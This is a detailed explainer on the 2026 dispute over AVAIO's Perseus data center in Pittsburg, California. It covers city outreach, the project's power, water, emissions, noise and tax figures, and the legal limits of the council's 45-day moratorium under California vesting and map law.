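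By the end of June the city had also expanded its website on the project, which it divided into project details, frequently asked questions, environmental documents and a record of approvals. Davis wrote that the answers now covered every concern from the 15 June meeting. He also offered to put the land sale documents online. He committed the city to a public dashboard with statistics on the data center's operations once it opens, which someone had suggested to him a couple of weeks earlier. A dashboard could help neighbors, who can't enforce the settlement themselves and would need data to show that AVAIO was breaking a promise.

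The portal also invites residents to "participate in the review process." This is a little misleading for Perseus, because the main step left was the building permits, which city staff issue without a public hearing.

The first event was an online session hosted by city staff, not the promised council workshop. The City of Pittsburg (2026) announced on 8 July that it would take place on 30 July, and encouraged residents to email their questions beforehand. Councilmember Jelani Killings said that the city clearly needed "a deeper conversation with our community." City Manager Darin Gale, who had taken the job long after the 2024 vote, said the city took residents' questions about water, energy, noise and the neighborhood seriously. The city planned to record the session for people who missed it. An online meeting is easier to attend than one at City Hall, but it also spared officials another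 evening in front of an angry crowd, and staff could explain the city's policy but not change it.

On 3 August, seven weeks after the big meeting, the council took up an agenda item covering data center policy, the AVAIO project and "direction to staff." Opponents planned a rally. KQED reported that day that no council member had publicly taken a position on Perseus since the backlash grew. In Oakley and Brentwood, by contrast, an elected official had responded to public anger by calling for the city to consider a ban. Perkins told KQED that the city and council had been "very quiet," and that this frightened many residents.

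She did recall one conversation, after a meeting in June, in which Killings suggested that Pittsburg was different from Oakley and Brentwood because it owns the Pittsburg Power Company. Killings did not respond when KQED asked about it. Killings and Councilmember Juan Antonio Banales also sat on a temporary council subcommittee on data centers and hydrogen. The subcommittee was only advisory, so the state's open-meeting law did not apply and the public could not attend. This was legal but awkward, because residents were already accusing the council of secrecy.

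Whatever direction the staff received on 3 August, the council did not adopt a moratorium for almost three more months.

### Did the city hide the project?

City officials say public involvement began in 2018. Davis wrote that community meetings ran from that year until the planning commission and council hearings in late 2024, and told Local News Matters that the city had gone "above and beyond" with hearings and mass emails. Much of this is accurate, and the charge of secrecy is false if it means that the city concealed Perseus. During the environmental review, the city held two meetings on 25 July 2024, one online in the morning and one at City Hall at 6 p.m., and accepted comments until 19 August. Even Burkholder, while attacking the city's response, wrote that officials had discussed and approved the project in public and that the press had covered it. He recalled little opposition at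 the council's 2024 hearing. Linde had followed the plans for eight years.

Still, counting from 2018 makes the city's record look better than it was. That year, the council publicly decided to close a golf course and look for a technology park. A resident who attended those meetings and then stopped paying attention would have had no particular reason to expect a data center with 37 diesel generators.

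Officials also had warnings that they were not reaching people. At the November 2024 hearing, Wolfgang Croskey, president of the Pittsburg Chamber of Commerce, and Nancy Parent, the city treasurer, raised concerns about the process and predicted a backlash. Croskey returned to the council in June 2026 and said that people had filled the room because of a bad process, not because of a data center. His complaint carries more weight than the same complaint from an opponent of the project, because a chamber of commerce president is unlikely to invent objections to a new business. Another warning came in January 2026, when Oakley residents turned out against a possible data center in their city. Burkholder thought Pittsburg should have started explaining Perseus to the public then.

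The city followed its ordinary procedure, and the zoning administrator approved the February 2026 changes to Perseus during the dispute in Oakley. Perkins started her petition four months later. By then, the 30-day deadline for filing environmental lawsuits had very likely passed for all of the city's approvals, so residents had to rely on political pressure.

Burkholder thought residents were partly responsible and should pay closer attention to local government well before construction starts. That's reasonable advice, but monitoring planning notices for eight years is a lot to expect of people with jobs and children. A sign at the golf course, which speakers proposed in June, would have cost very little and reached everyone who drove past. The residents' most defensible complaint is that the city gave legally sufficient notice in ways that predictably missed most of the people affected,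 and didn't do more after its own treasurer warned it.

### Threats against council members

In September another council member, Arlene Kobata, told NBC Bay Area that a woman angry about the data center's approval had approached her at a public event and, during a heated exchange, grabbed her and shoved her several times. Maxwell, who relayed the interview on the news site SFist on 18 September, wrote that Kobata had also received hostile emails and death threats, and that others involved with the project had been harassed. Maxwell did not connect the woman with any campaign group.

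Kobata was not on the council when it approved the project in 2024, but she had supported it earlier as a planning commissioner, on the grounds that it complied with California's environmental rules. She said that despite the threats, she still believed Perseus would not harm residents or drain local resources, and that she would keep speaking up for it. The rest of the council had said little about Perseus all summer. Mayor Adams condemned the threats and said residents should be able to oppose the project without resorting to violence.

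### The reported pause

Maxwell also wrote that the city had "reportedly paused further action on the development" while it did more outreach. This is probably wrong if it means work on Perseus had stopped. KQED reported in early August that the data center was expected to be running in 2027, and later that month the state posted its notice on clearing and grading the land. There is no sign that the council had voted to stop anything.

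KALW's *Pittsburg will host virtual engagement session on data centers* (2026), a short radio item from late July, described construction as already in progress. Some early site work may have begun, but permits were outstanding and the state's notice was still weeks away, so AVAIO was probably not yet putting up the building. The "pause" most likely meant that city officials were holding off on new data center decisions during the outreach, and the report probably extended this to Perseus by mistake. The council's first formal pause was the 45-day moratorium of 26 October.

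## What Perseus would use, emit and pay

Most of the published figures on Perseus come from the *Application for Small Power Plant Exemption*, which AVAIO's subsidiary, Pittsburg Data Hub, filed with the state in February 2024. City officials later relied on many of them when answering residents. California Energy Commission staff reviewed the project independently, which makes the figures more credible, but they are still a developer's forecasts for an unbuilt data center.

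They also cover only Perseus, which is Phase I of the technology park. Estimates for the whole park depend on what AVAIO builds in Phases II and III. (An acre-foot of water is about 326,000 gallons.)

| | Perseus (Phase I) | All three phases |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 347,740 square feet | About 1.1 million square feet |
| Peak electricity demand | 92 megawatts | Up to 500 megawatts, by AVAIO's account |
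| Water per year | 65.69 acre-feet | 169.15 acre-feet, if Phases II and III use water like offices |
| Employees | 20 to 30 | About 1,582, if other kinds of business fill Phases II and III |

### Electricity: 92, 99 or 500 megawatts

Residents worried about the long-term cost of power and the strain on the grid. Kyri Baker, an energy researcher at the University of Colorado, called such concerns understandable in ABC7 News' *Massive data center projects spark backlash and protest* (2026). Baker said that, on such a large scale, "we haven't seen something like this so close to people."

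AVAIO plans six server halls, two on each floor. Each would hold 10 megawatts of computing equipment and need up to 15 megawatts in all, with cooling accounting for most of the difference. The halls would therefore need up to 90 megawatts, and the offices and building systems presumably account for the other 2 megawatts of the 92-megawatt total. Pittsburg Data Hub calculated that total for the hottest hour of the past 20 years, with every server at full load. In average weather the building would need 71.4 megawatts, and in the company's experience tenants use only 85% to 90% of the computing capacity they lease.

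Running at 71.4 megawatts all year, Perseus would use about 625 million kilowatt-hours. That is as much as roughly 95,000 California homes use at 6,500 kilowatt-hours each, and several times the number of homes in Pittsburg. The same estimates imply that the building would be fairly efficient, with an average power usage effectiveness of about 1.19, so AVAIO already expected to do better than the 1.27 it later accepted in the settlement.

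In December 2025 AVAIO Digital advertised "99MW of secured capacity" without explaining why this differed from the 92-megawatt figure. Most likely, 92 megawatts is the most the building would need and 99 is the most AVAIO has arranged to take from the grid. The planned substation fits this explanation, since it could deliver about 100 megawatts with one of its two transformers out of service. Both figures are below the state exemption's 100-megawatt limit. The backup generators could produce more than 100 megawatts, but much of the extra capacity is spare because each server hall has six generators and needs only five.

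AVAIO Digital also wrote that the specific plan "allows AVAIO to develop up to 500MW" and that the campus could grow in multiple 99-megawatt phases. The city has approved only one data center there. If AVAIO filled all the floor space in Phases II and III with data centers as dense as Perseus, they would add about 200 megawatts, for a total of about 290. AVAIO would have to pack in equipment much more tightly to reach 500. The 500-megawatt figure is probably a sales pitch for the site's potential, but it gave residents a good reason to ask about the later phases.

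### A separate utility on a shared grid

Jordan Davis, the economic development director, addressed worries about the grid in the June 2026 email that Contra Costa News published, writing that Perseus "does not draw from the utility that serves your home. Full stop." Pittsburg Power Company will sell Perseus its electricity, while the city's homes buy theirs from PG&E. Davis compared the two utilities to competing businesses that can't share resources, and wrote that they would use separate transmission lines.

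This is only partly right. Perseus would connect directly to a transmission line, which carries electricity over long distances at high voltage, so it would not load the smaller distribution lines and transformers that serve nearby neighborhoods. But PG&E operates the transmission system. Under the 2024 plans, PG&E would build a switching station on the site and connect it to an existing 230-kilovolt line. In February 2026, the City of Pittsburg approved a move to another nearby line. Pittsburg Power Company would bill AVAIO for the power, but the power would arrive over the same regional grid that supplies PG&E's customers.

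Davis's own account supports this. Pittsburg Power Company and PG&E jointly studied which upgrades would keep the grid stable. They would have had little need to do so if their systems were separate.

Perseus would need its full 92 megawatts in the hottest hours, when home air conditioners are also working hardest. A large new customer would worsen a regional power shortage whichever utility billed it, although Davis wrote that Perseus would not compete with homes for the same supply. SFist's *East Bay Residents Fight Plans for Massive Data Center* (2026) reported that the city's talk of separate infrastructure had done little to ease opponents' concerns about regional strain, and the opponents were right on this point. But the effect of one building would be small, since 92 megawatts is about 0.2% of the roughly 50,000 that California's main grid has had to supply on its days of highest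 demand.

The city also said that AVAIO was "fully funding" about $100 million in grid upgrades, which would benefit PG&E customers too. Davis argued that PG&E would eventually have had to do this work anyway and charge residents for it. If AVAIO bears the cost permanently, the public benefits. But developers sometimes only advance the money for grid upgrades and recover it later from the rates that everyone pays. The city promised that ratepayers would pay for none of the work, but whether they do depends on the terms AVAIO and Pittsburg Power Company have agreed with PG&E.

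### Water

Data centers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and many remove it by evaporating water, which is where figures like millions of gallons a day come from. Perseus would instead circulate water through a closed loop of sealed pipes. The water would pick up heat from the building, and air-cooled chillers would use fans to release that heat outdoors. Because the water wouldn't evaporate, the operator would fill the pipes once and not have to keep replacing it.

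Pittsburg Data Hub estimated that Perseus would still use an average of 58,407 gallons of recycled water a day, including 41,177 for the server halls and 17,010 for irrigation. Water would humidify the air in the server halls, and the chillers have an optional spray that wets their coils in hot weather to reduce the electricity they need. The filters that clean the recycled water would discharge about a quarter of it as wastewater. People in the building would use another 196 gallons of drinking water a day.

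Davis gave the estimate as "about 0.058 million gallons" without saying that this was per day. The 0.27 million gallons Davis gave for the golf course is also a daily figure. *Water Supply Assessment and Written Verification of Supply* (Sterbenz, 2024) put the course's use at about 300 acre-feet a year, or 268,000 gallons a day. Perseus would therefore use a little over a fifth as much water, as the city said.

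However, this comparison makes Perseus look better than it should. City officials said the golf course used its water "on the same site," but the course covered about 175 acres and Perseus would cover 22. Perseus would use about 2,660 gallons per acre per day, compared with about 1,530 for the golf course. The course also closed in 2018, so all of Perseus's water use would be new demand.

The recycled water supply can easily meet that demand. Delta Diablo, the local wastewater agency, produced an average of 7.5 million gallons of recycled water a day in 2023, and Perseus would take less than 1% of it. The storage tank on the site has a backup link to the drinking water system, so Davis slightly overstated the case in writing that the project had no connection to residents' drinking water. The settlement also lets AVAIO use other water if the recycled supply fails. Unless that happens, Perseus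 would use about as much drinking water as one or two households.

A long drought would make little difference to this. In its 2020 water plan, the city projected that demand would exceed supply in the fourth and fifth consecutive dry years, and it planned to respond with restrictions and more groundwater pumping. The Center for Biological Diversity had objected that the water assessment relied on normal years. That was only partly fair, because Sterbenz did examine dry years but assumed they wouldn't reduce the supply of recycled water.

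Sterbenz's estimate of 169.15 acre-feet for all three phases assumes Phases II and III would use water at the rate of offices and shops. If AVAIO built data centers there that used as much water per acre as Perseus, the total would be about 228 acre-feet, still less than the golf course used.

Actual water use may be much lower than any of these estimates. According to Davis, AVAIO has since said that it won't spray its equipment at all. This would save water, but the chillers would need more electricity on the days when the grid has the least spare capacity. Davis didn't describe the change as a binding condition, and as recently as December 2025 AVAIO was promoting its recycled water supply as an advantage for cooling.

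### Diesel exhaust and carbon

The city expects each of the 37 backup generators to run no more than about 50 hours a year. At that rate, Davis wrote, they would emit about 4,209 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights greenhouse gases by how much they warm the climate. The regional air district's threshold for significant emissions is 10,000 tons.

The fuel figures in the state application roughly confirm the estimate. A pair of generators burns about 9,700 gallons of diesel in 24 hours, so all 37 would burn about 374,000 gallons in 50 hours and release about 3,800 tons of carbon dioxide. AVAIO plans to use renewable diesel, made from plant oils and animal fats, whenever it can get enough.

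Fifty hours is a generous allowance for testing. Pittsburg Data Hub planned to run each generator for up to 15 minutes a month, plus four hours a year at full load, or about seven hours a year. A long power failure could push the generators' running time past 50 hours, but they would have to run for about five days to emit 10,000 tons. The city said the transmission line that will supply Perseus had not failed in more than 10 years.

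The 4,209 tons exclude emissions from the electricity that Perseus would buy, which is by far its largest use of energy. Pittsburg Data Hub counted those emissions as zero because AVAIO will buy carbon-free power or credits. AVAIO Digital has also noted that more than 90% of the area's grid power comes from carbon-free sources. PG&E's 2022 mix was cleaner still, with only 4.8% from natural gas, but Perseus would use so much electricity that even this mix would mean about 12,000 tons a year, nearly three times the estimate for the generators. Pittsburg Power Company's own mix could be better or worse. AVAIO was entitled to leave purchased power out of its comparison with the threshold, which applies to equipment on the site. The 4,209 tons are therefore a fair estimate for the generators, but a poor measure of the data center's overall effect on the climate.

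Neighbors have more reason to worry about soot and nitrogen oxides, which can damage lungs and aggravate asthma. The Center for Biological Diversity noted in its lawsuit that the American Lung Association gave Contra Costa County failing grades for ozone and particle pollution in 2024. Pittsburg Data Hub modeled the air around the site during generator testing and found that it would meet all state and federal standards except two daily limits on particles, which the area already exceeds without Perseus. The company judged the project's own contribution too small to be significant. It also estimated that health risks at schools, homes and other sensitive places within 1,000 meters would be well below the air district's thresholds.

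These results are reassuring about routine testing but less informative about a day-long blackout, when most of the generators would run at once. Each generator has a catalytic system that removes nitrogen oxides from its exhaust. AVAIO must offset the rest with pollution cuts elsewhere in the region, which don't help people living next to the data center.

The distance to the junior high school also matters, because CEQA asks agencies to consider hazardous emissions within a quarter mile of a school. Pittsburg Data Hub put the school about a third of a mile north of the site, outside that range. The Center put it 640 feet from the technology park, which is inside the range. They may have measured from different points.

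### Noise

City officials told residents that the environmental report found the increase in noise would be "imperceptible" at the nearby school, homes and church. The generators would be the loudest machines on the site but would rarely run, so noise from the cooling equipment, which would run day and night, matters more. Officials argued that the closed loop avoids the large evaporative cooling fans that cause much of the noise at other data centers. This is a fair point, but air-cooled chillers need fans too. AVAIO plans to put rooftop machinery on a platform 85 feet above the ground, behind a sound screen that rises to 94 feet.

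The nearest residential property line is more than 400 feet north of the building. In the 2024 plans, the substation is also on the north side, so its humming transformers would be closer to those homes than the building is. The city has since approved layout changes that may have moved the substation.

The generators would stand on the west side of the building. Davis wrote that the building would separate them from the homes, but this is more accurate for the houses to the east than for those to the north. The original plans showed generators stacked in pairs in a yard, with a 60-foot perforated metal screen across its west end. By June 2026 the city was describing a second structure around the manufacturer's enclosures. This structure should block more sound, and would be in addition to the louvers and insulated panels that the settlement requires.

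The city's summary for residents gave no decibel levels, and its account of the noise review is inconsistent. Davis wrote that the environmental report had required extensive mitigation for noise, but when the city released the draft report in 2024, it did not list noise among the potentially significant effects. The noise prediction may well be correct, but only measurements at the property line after Perseus opens can confirm it. The city could publish those measurements on its promised dashboard.

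### Wildfire

All of Phase I lies in the wildland-urban interface, the zone where buildings meet flammable vegetation. Fire had damaged trees on the abandoned golf course when Pittsburg Data Hub described the site in 2024. AVAIO would store about 368,600 gallons of diesel there, enough to run the data center for more than 24 hours.

Davis considered whether a fire could start at the data center and spread, and whether a grass fire could reach it from the hills. Each generator would have its own fire suppression system inside an enclosure designed to contain a fire. AVAIO would have to keep weeds and dry grass cut, and the canal and a parking area would separate the building from the hills. Davis added that a fire truck is 2,000 feet away and that firefighters would have their own entrance from West Leland Road. AVAIO would also divide the diesel among many double-walled tanks, the largest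 of which hold about 10,500 gallons, so a single leak could not release all of it.

A maintained site is probably less likely to spread a grass fire than a golf course where tall weeds have grown since 2018. A fire that reached the fuel would be much more serious than a grass fire, but the design makes such a fire unlikely. But Davis overstated the case by quoting a passage from the environmental report that concluded no mitigation was necessary. That passage was about installing infrastructure. In its 2024 notice, the city listed wildfire among the effects that could be significant without mitigation.

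### Taxes and electricity sales

Davis used a $1 billion project as an example of what the public might gain. California's basic property tax is 1% of assessed value, so the project would pay $10 million a year. The city would receive 18.3% of that, or $1.83 million, and the Contra Costa County Fire Protection District would receive 14.25%, or $1.425 million. Schools, the county and other agencies would share the remaining $6.7 million, approximately.

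The example covers only Perseus, and the $1 billion figure is an assumption. At $800 million, the cost reported in the trade press, the city's share would be about $1.46 million and the fire district's about $1.14 million. Revenue would also vary from year to year because California taxes business equipment on its current value. Servers lose value quickly, so tax payments would fall as the servers aged and rise when tenants replaced them.

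The city's $1.83 million would equal about 3% of its $62.8 million general fund budget. That would help a city with a projected deficit, but it would not transform Pittsburg's finances. The city would also receive one-time payments for permits and land.

Electricity sales might bring in more than the property tax. If Perseus used 625 million kilowatt-hours a year, Pittsburg Power Company would make $6.25 million a year for each cent of profit per kilowatt-hour. A profit of three-tenths of a cent would match the city's share of the property tax. Davis argued that this revenue would pay for community projects but didn't estimate how much there would be. AVAIO Digital has advertised "the lowest power costs in the market" and support from "municipal incentives," which suggests that the city's profit per kilowatt-hour may be small. The price in the power contract is probably the most important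 missing number in the debate about money.

### Jobs

Perseus would have 20 to 30 employees. Construction would employ about 100 people on average and about 150 at its peak, but only for about 18 months.

The environmental report projected about 1,582 employees for the whole technology park, according to the Center's lawsuit. Perseus would take up 29% of the land but provide less than 2% of those jobs, so nearly all the rest would have to come from Phases II and III. If AVAIO built data centers there too, with as few workers for their size as Perseus, the entire park would employ only about 65 to 95 people. That would be a poor result for land the city reclassified as an "employment center," in a place where Davis has said people struggle to find work.

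Davis expected further jobs at companies that want to be near a data center. This is possible, but customers can use a data center's computers from anywhere with a fast connection, so they have little need to move to Pittsburg. The small workforce would benefit neighbors by keeping traffic very low once Perseus opened, at 12 to 15 visitors a day, including deliveries.

### Home prices

Homeowners feared that a data center would lower their property values. The environmental report doesn't cover these because they aren't an environmental effect. Davis wrote that the city had done its own research and found more evidence that prices rise, citing a George Mason University study in which homes closer to data centers tended to sell for more.

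The explanation that Davis quoted from the study weakens this argument. Data centers tend to go where there are good roads, reliable utilities and nearby jobs, which home buyers also want. Houses near data centers could therefore cost more even if the data centers lowered their value. A better test would compare prices in the same neighborhoods before and after a data center opened, with similar neighborhoods as a control. The study, as Davis described it, is a reason to doubt that data centers always ruin property values, but it doesn't show what will happen to home values on the edge of the old golf course when a building more than 80 feet tall replaces the open land.

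## What a 45-day pause can and cannot stop under California law

Section 65858 of California's Government Code lets a city stop approving a type of building almost immediately. Revoking an approval is much harder, and Pittsburg had approved the design of Perseus more than ten months before the council voted for a pause. The main limit on this power is the law of vested rights, which lets developers finish some projects under the old rules even if a council later bans that type of building.

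### How section 65858 works

Changing zoning normally takes months of hearings and votes, and the new ordinance takes effect 30 days after the final vote. Section 65858 lets a council skip those steps and adopt an "interim ordinance" in one evening. According to Public.Law's *Government Code section 36937*, an urgency ordinance takes effect immediately if it states the facts behind the urgency and four-fifths of the council vote for it.

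Section 65858 lets a council ban only uses that might conflict with a general plan, specific plan or zoning proposal, according to the text on the legal reference site FindLaw. The city must already be considering or studying that proposal, or intend to study it "within a reasonable time." A council that pauses data centers therefore needs some plan to write new rules for them.

The council must also find "a current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and conclude that approving more permits would cause it. "Welfare" is a broad word. The permits can include building permits, so the statute's wording alone does not exempt a project like Perseus. To extend a pause on apartment buildings, a city must meet a much stricter test, with written findings of a specific, measurable harm to health or safety, but that test does not apply to data centers.

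Pittsburg has five council members, so four must vote for the ordinance, and two can block it. The same rule applies to every extension. The first ordinance lasts 45 days, and ten days before it expires the council must issue a written report on what the city has done about the problem that led to the pause. For an ordinance adopted on 26 October 2026, the dates are:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | The council adopts the pause |
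| 30 November 2026 | The written report is due |
| 10 December 2026 | The pause ends unless the council has extended it |
| 25 October 2027 | A first extension, of 10 months and 15 days, would end |
| 25 October 2028 | A second extension, of one year, would end, and no more are possible |

A council can instead give public notice and hold a hearing before it adopts the first ordinance. It can then extend the ordinance once, by 22 months and 15 days, which would also end on 25 October 2028. Either way, the two-year moratorium that speakers demanded in June is about the longest the statute allows, and a council can reach it only in stages.

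An extension requires a public hearing. When the City of Pittsburg announced its 2024 hearing on the technology park, it said state law required a newspaper notice at least ten days ahead. To extend the pause on 10 December, the last possible day, the city would have had to publish its notice by 30 November, the day the written report was due.

Pittsburg also can't let the pause lapse and then adopt the same one again. A second interim ordinance on the same property ends when the first one does, unless the council is responding to a different event or set of circumstances. This makes the decision on the first extension more important than the 45-day ordinance itself. Forty-five days is enough to draft new zoning for data centers, but hardly enough to take it through the planning commission, two council votes and the 30-day wait.

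### What courts have allowed

An ordinance is invalid if the council doesn't make the required findings, according to the California Attorney General's *Urgency Ordinances and Ministerial Approval of Housing Projects* (2023). The letter cites a 2019 case about Huntington Park, a city near Los Angeles that had temporarily banned new charter schools. The city justified the ban by pointing to "numerous inquiries and requests" from people who wanted to open them. The appeals court held that such inquiries were not a current and immediate threat, according to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

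This could be a problem for Pittsburg. AVAIO had advertised room for up to 500 megawatts on the site, but an advertisement is no more of a threat than an inquiry. The city's specific plan would give it a better argument, because the zoning administrator "shall" approve a data center that meets the plan's standards. Once a developer applied, it might be too late for the city to change the rules. A judge might accept that argument or say the city should wait for an application. But a lawsuit would probably outlast a 45-day ordinance, so weak findings matter more for a long extension.

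In *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court*, Sills (1999) wrote for the appeals court that section 65858 doesn't allow a city to ban the processing of developers' applications during a pause. San Juan Capistrano, in Orange County, had tried to do this, and a builders' group sued. The finding required for a pause concerns the danger of approving more projects, and staff don't approve a project by reading its plans or asking for missing documents.

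A developer could therefore have applied to build a second data center in Pittsburg the morning after the vote, and city staff would have had to start reviewing the application. The pause could only delay approval. Some cities have ignored this limit or risked exceeding it. Nearby Oakley's ordinance halts both "processing and approval," according to NoticeRegistry's *Ordinance* (2026), and the halt on processing looks vulnerable to a legal challenge.

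### Vested rights and Perseus

City officials have described Perseus as approved, and Hughes reported that the pause applied to "future data center construction phases." But city approval does not automatically give a developer the right to build a project.

In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), the California Supreme Court set the basic rule that a developer gets a vested right to build only after it has a building permit and, relying on it in good faith, has done substantial work and taken on substantial liabilities. Avco had county approval to subdivide land near the Orange County coast and had spent more than $2 million on work such as storm drains and streets when a new coastal protection law took effect. Avco argued that this work gave it a vested right to build, but the court ruled against it because it had no building permits.

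That rule probably did not protect Perseus in October 2026. CoStar News' *Bay Area data center moves forward despite pushback* (December 2025) reported that construction would begin soon, but the city manager said in August 2026 that the project still needed permits. Clearing and grading the site would not have been enough, nor would AVAIO's years of studies. The rule might protect Perseus if the city issued a building permit in September or October and AVAIO began substantial work at once, but there is no sign that this happened.

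The state legislature softened the *Avco* rule in the 1980s by creating the vesting tentative map, in section 66498.1 and following. When a city approves the map, long before it issues any building permit, the developer gets a vested right to build. The municipal code of Atherton, a town south of San Francisco, restates the state rule as a right to build "in substantial compliance with the ordinances, policies and standards" in force when the city accepted the map application as complete.

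AVAIO's map most likely froze the rules of the 2024 specific plan, in which data centers are a permitted use. AVAIO applied for the map before the council adopted that plan, when the older industrial zoning was still in effect. But the state rule has an exception for cities that have already formally begun changing their plans or zoning, and another for changes the developer itself requested.

Even after approving a vesting map, a city may deny a permit or add conditions to it on two grounds, according to Monterey Municipal Code's *Division 2.1. Relating to Vesting Tentative Maps*. The first is that the permit would otherwise put people in the subdivision or the immediate community in a condition "dangerous to their health or safety," and the second is that state or federal law requires the denial. The first ground is harder to meet than the finding required for a moratorium, because a threat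 to "welfare" is not enough.

The health and safety exception is the only obvious way the council could have included Perseus in the pause, but the city's own record weakens the case for using it. The council had certified an environmental report that found no significant harm after mitigation. In the June email published by Contra Costa News, Jordan Davis, the economic development director, wrote that the city would not be considering the project if the review had found a health or safety risk it couldn't adequately address. To use the exception, the council would have needed new evidence of danger, and the speeches at the June meeting were mostly about noise, water, land use and notice. New state legislation on data centers could also apply to Perseus, through the exception for state law.

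Developers can also get vested rights through a development agreement, in which the city freezes its rules for a set number of years, usually in return for public benefits. The city's notice for the November 2024 hearing lists the environmental report, the map, the rezoning and the specific plan, but no development agreement. The 2025 settlement with the Center for Biological Diversity leaves the city's regulatory powers intact, so it doesn't serve as a substitute.

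The vesting map is almost certainly the legal basis for leaving Perseus out of the pause, even though officials publicly talked about "approval." That basis is fairly strong. The council could have included Perseus, but it would probably have lost if AVAIO had sued.

### Does the map also protect Phases II and III?

If the map protects Perseus because it froze the rules for the land, it may protect later data centers too. The map covers all 76 acres, not just Phase I's 22, and the permitted uses described in the City of Pittsburg's *Notice of Availability* apply to the whole area. AVAIO could argue that a second data center would also be "in substantial compliance" with the 2024 rules, so a 2026 ban can't apply to it.

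On the text alone, AVAIO has the better argument. The city could reply that the council never approved a data center in those phases. The environmental report assumed one only for Phase I, and each later building needs its own permit. But a vesting map protects a developer against changes in the rules even if the developer has no finished building design. If AVAIO is right, the pause could not have stopped the data centers residents were most likely to see next, and would mainly have affected proposals elsewhere in Pittsburg.

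But the vested right also includes the limits in the 2024 rules. Under the specific plan chapter attached to Funderburg's memo, the zoning administrator can approve a building only if enough supporting infrastructure is "existing or available." AVAIO has advertised 99 megawatts of secured capacity, and Perseus could use 92 of them. A second large data center would therefore need a new power supply, and the administrator could turn it down until AVAIO had one. AVAIO would also need an amendment from the council to build more floor space than the plan allows.

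Environmental review may be a bigger obstacle to a second data center. The plan exempts later buildings from further review if they are consistent with it, unless they have significant effects particular to the project or its site. The city must also check each application for substantial changes or new information since the 2024 report. The water study assumed that Phases II and III would use water the way offices and shops do. Dozens more diesel generators would be a substantial change from that assumption, and a vesting map does not exempt a developer from CEQA. These rules can't guarantee that the city would refuse a second data center, but they would give it months to study one, with or without a moratorium.

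AVAIO had little reason to challenge the moratorium in court during the 45 days. It had no approval for a data center in Phase II or III, and a lawsuit would have antagonized the council while Perseus still needed permits. It would have more to lose from a two-year extension.

### Was the map still in force?

A tentative map normally expires 24 months after approval, according to California's *Government Code Section 66452.6* (2025). Pittsburg's council approved AVAIO's map on 4 November 2024, so without extra time it would have expired on 4 November 2026, nine days after the council voted for the pause.

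A developer must normally file a final map, the version that legally creates the lots, before the tentative map expires. If it doesn't, it has to start again with a new map and loses the vested right. AVAIO had several ways to avoid this:

| Circumstance | Tentative map lasts until |
|---|---|
| Pittsburg adds nothing to the basic life | 4 November 2026 |
| AVAIO applied for an extension just before that date | 3 January 2027, or the city's decision if earlier |
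| The pause counts as a "development moratorium" and ends on 10 December | 9 April 2027 |
| Pittsburg's code adds the maximum 24 months | 4 November 2028 |
| AVAIO filed a final map for one phase and qualifies for the 48-month extension | 4 November 2030 |

The city's own rule on when tentative maps expire is in *Chapter 17.20 Tentative and Vesting Tentative Maps* of its municipal code. State law lets the city use that chapter to extend every map by up to 24 months. The city can also extend an individual map by up to six years if the developer applies in time, and filing the application keeps the map from expiring for up to 60 days.

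The April 2027 date comes from a rule under which the pause could help AVAIO. A development moratorium suspends the period before a map expires. When the moratorium ends, the map remains valid for the time it had left or 120 days, whichever is longer. AVAIO's map might have had only nine days left, in which case it would get 120. If the council extended the pause until October 2028, the map would last until February 2029.

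However, the rule covers only government actions that prevent or delay the approval of a final map. Pittsburg's pause was on data centers, and AVAIO could presumably divide its land into lots without permission to build a data center, so the pause probably didn't stop the clock. If the city had refused to process a final map because of the pause, AVAIO would have had a much better claim.

The Center for Biological Diversity's lawsuit might also have delayed the map's expiration. If the developer asks, a city can suspend a map's expiration for up to five years while a lawsuit challenges the approval. The Center for Biological Diversity (2025) filed a request to put its case on hold, but that paused only the litigation. Suspending the map's expiration would have required a separate request from AVAIO to the city, and it is unclear whether AVAIO made one.

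The 48-month extension is for developers who must spend about $237,000 or more, adjusted for inflation, on public improvements outside their property. AVAIO may need to qualify through work other than the roughly $100 million in grid upgrades it is supposed to fund, because the statute's list of public improvements includes roads, storm drains, sewers, water facilities and lighting, but not transmission lines.

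There is slight evidence that AVAIO has already rearranged the lots. The city's 2024 notice listed three old parcels, but by February 2026 Perseus had its own parcel number, 095-160-008, according to CEQAnet's *Pittsburg Data Hub, AP-25-0113 (CDR Modification)*. AVAIO might have filed a final map for Phase I, or someone might only have merged or adjusted the two old parcels north of the canal, which the specific plan already treated as separate from the land to the south. If AVAIO did file a final map, its vested right for that phase would last at least a year after recording, and longer if it applied for a building permit in that time.

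A new state law, SB 1169, extends the life of tentative maps. It was enacted on 20 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1169* (2026). The June version would have raised the basic life from two years to eight, but the Assembly Committee on Local Government's *SB 1169* (2026) suggested four. The bill's supporters were mostly housing groups, but the subdivision rules it changes also apply to industrial land. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so this one probably came too late to save a map that expired in November, though it might extend one that was still valid in 2027.

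The map was in force on the night of the vote even in the worst case for AVAIO, so the council was right to assume that Perseus was protected then. It was probably still in force in early December, because a developer with an $800 million project is unlikely to forget an expiration date that it can postpone by filing an application. If AVAIO did need an extension, the city had some leverage because it can refuse one. If the planning commission refused, AVAIO could appeal to the council within 15 days. A refusal would matter most for Phases II and III, where AVAIO had no other claim to a vested right.

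### What else a city can do about an approved project

A city can revoke a permit after a hearing, but it needs a reason, such as fraud in the application or a serious breach of the permit's conditions. AVAIO has barely begun to use its permits, so it has had little chance to breach their conditions. If the council revoked them because residents objected, AVAIO could ask a court to restore them and to make the city pay for its losses. Pittsburg's yearly general fund budget is less than a tenth of Perseus's expected cost. AVAIO hasn't spent most of that money yet, but having to compensate it for even a small part of the project's cost would be a serious problem for the city.

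The city could try to buy AVAIO out. If AVAIO has paid for the land, the price would depend on the land's current value, which the approvals have probably raised well above the roughly $10.5 million sale price. If AVAIO refused to sell, the city could use eminent domain, the power to take property for a public use such as a park, but this requires four of the five council votes and fair compensation. Either way, the city would lose the taxes and electricity sales it expects from Perseus. If AVAIO misses its payment deadline, the city could use its option to take back the land for far less, but the council can't force AVAIO to miss the deadline.

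Pittsburg also owns the utility that is supposed to supply the data center. Refusing to sell electricity to the project would stop it more effectively than most zoning rules could. But the refusal would risk a lawsuit for breach of contract if the utility has already committed to serve Perseus, and a court might see it as an attempt to get around the vesting map.

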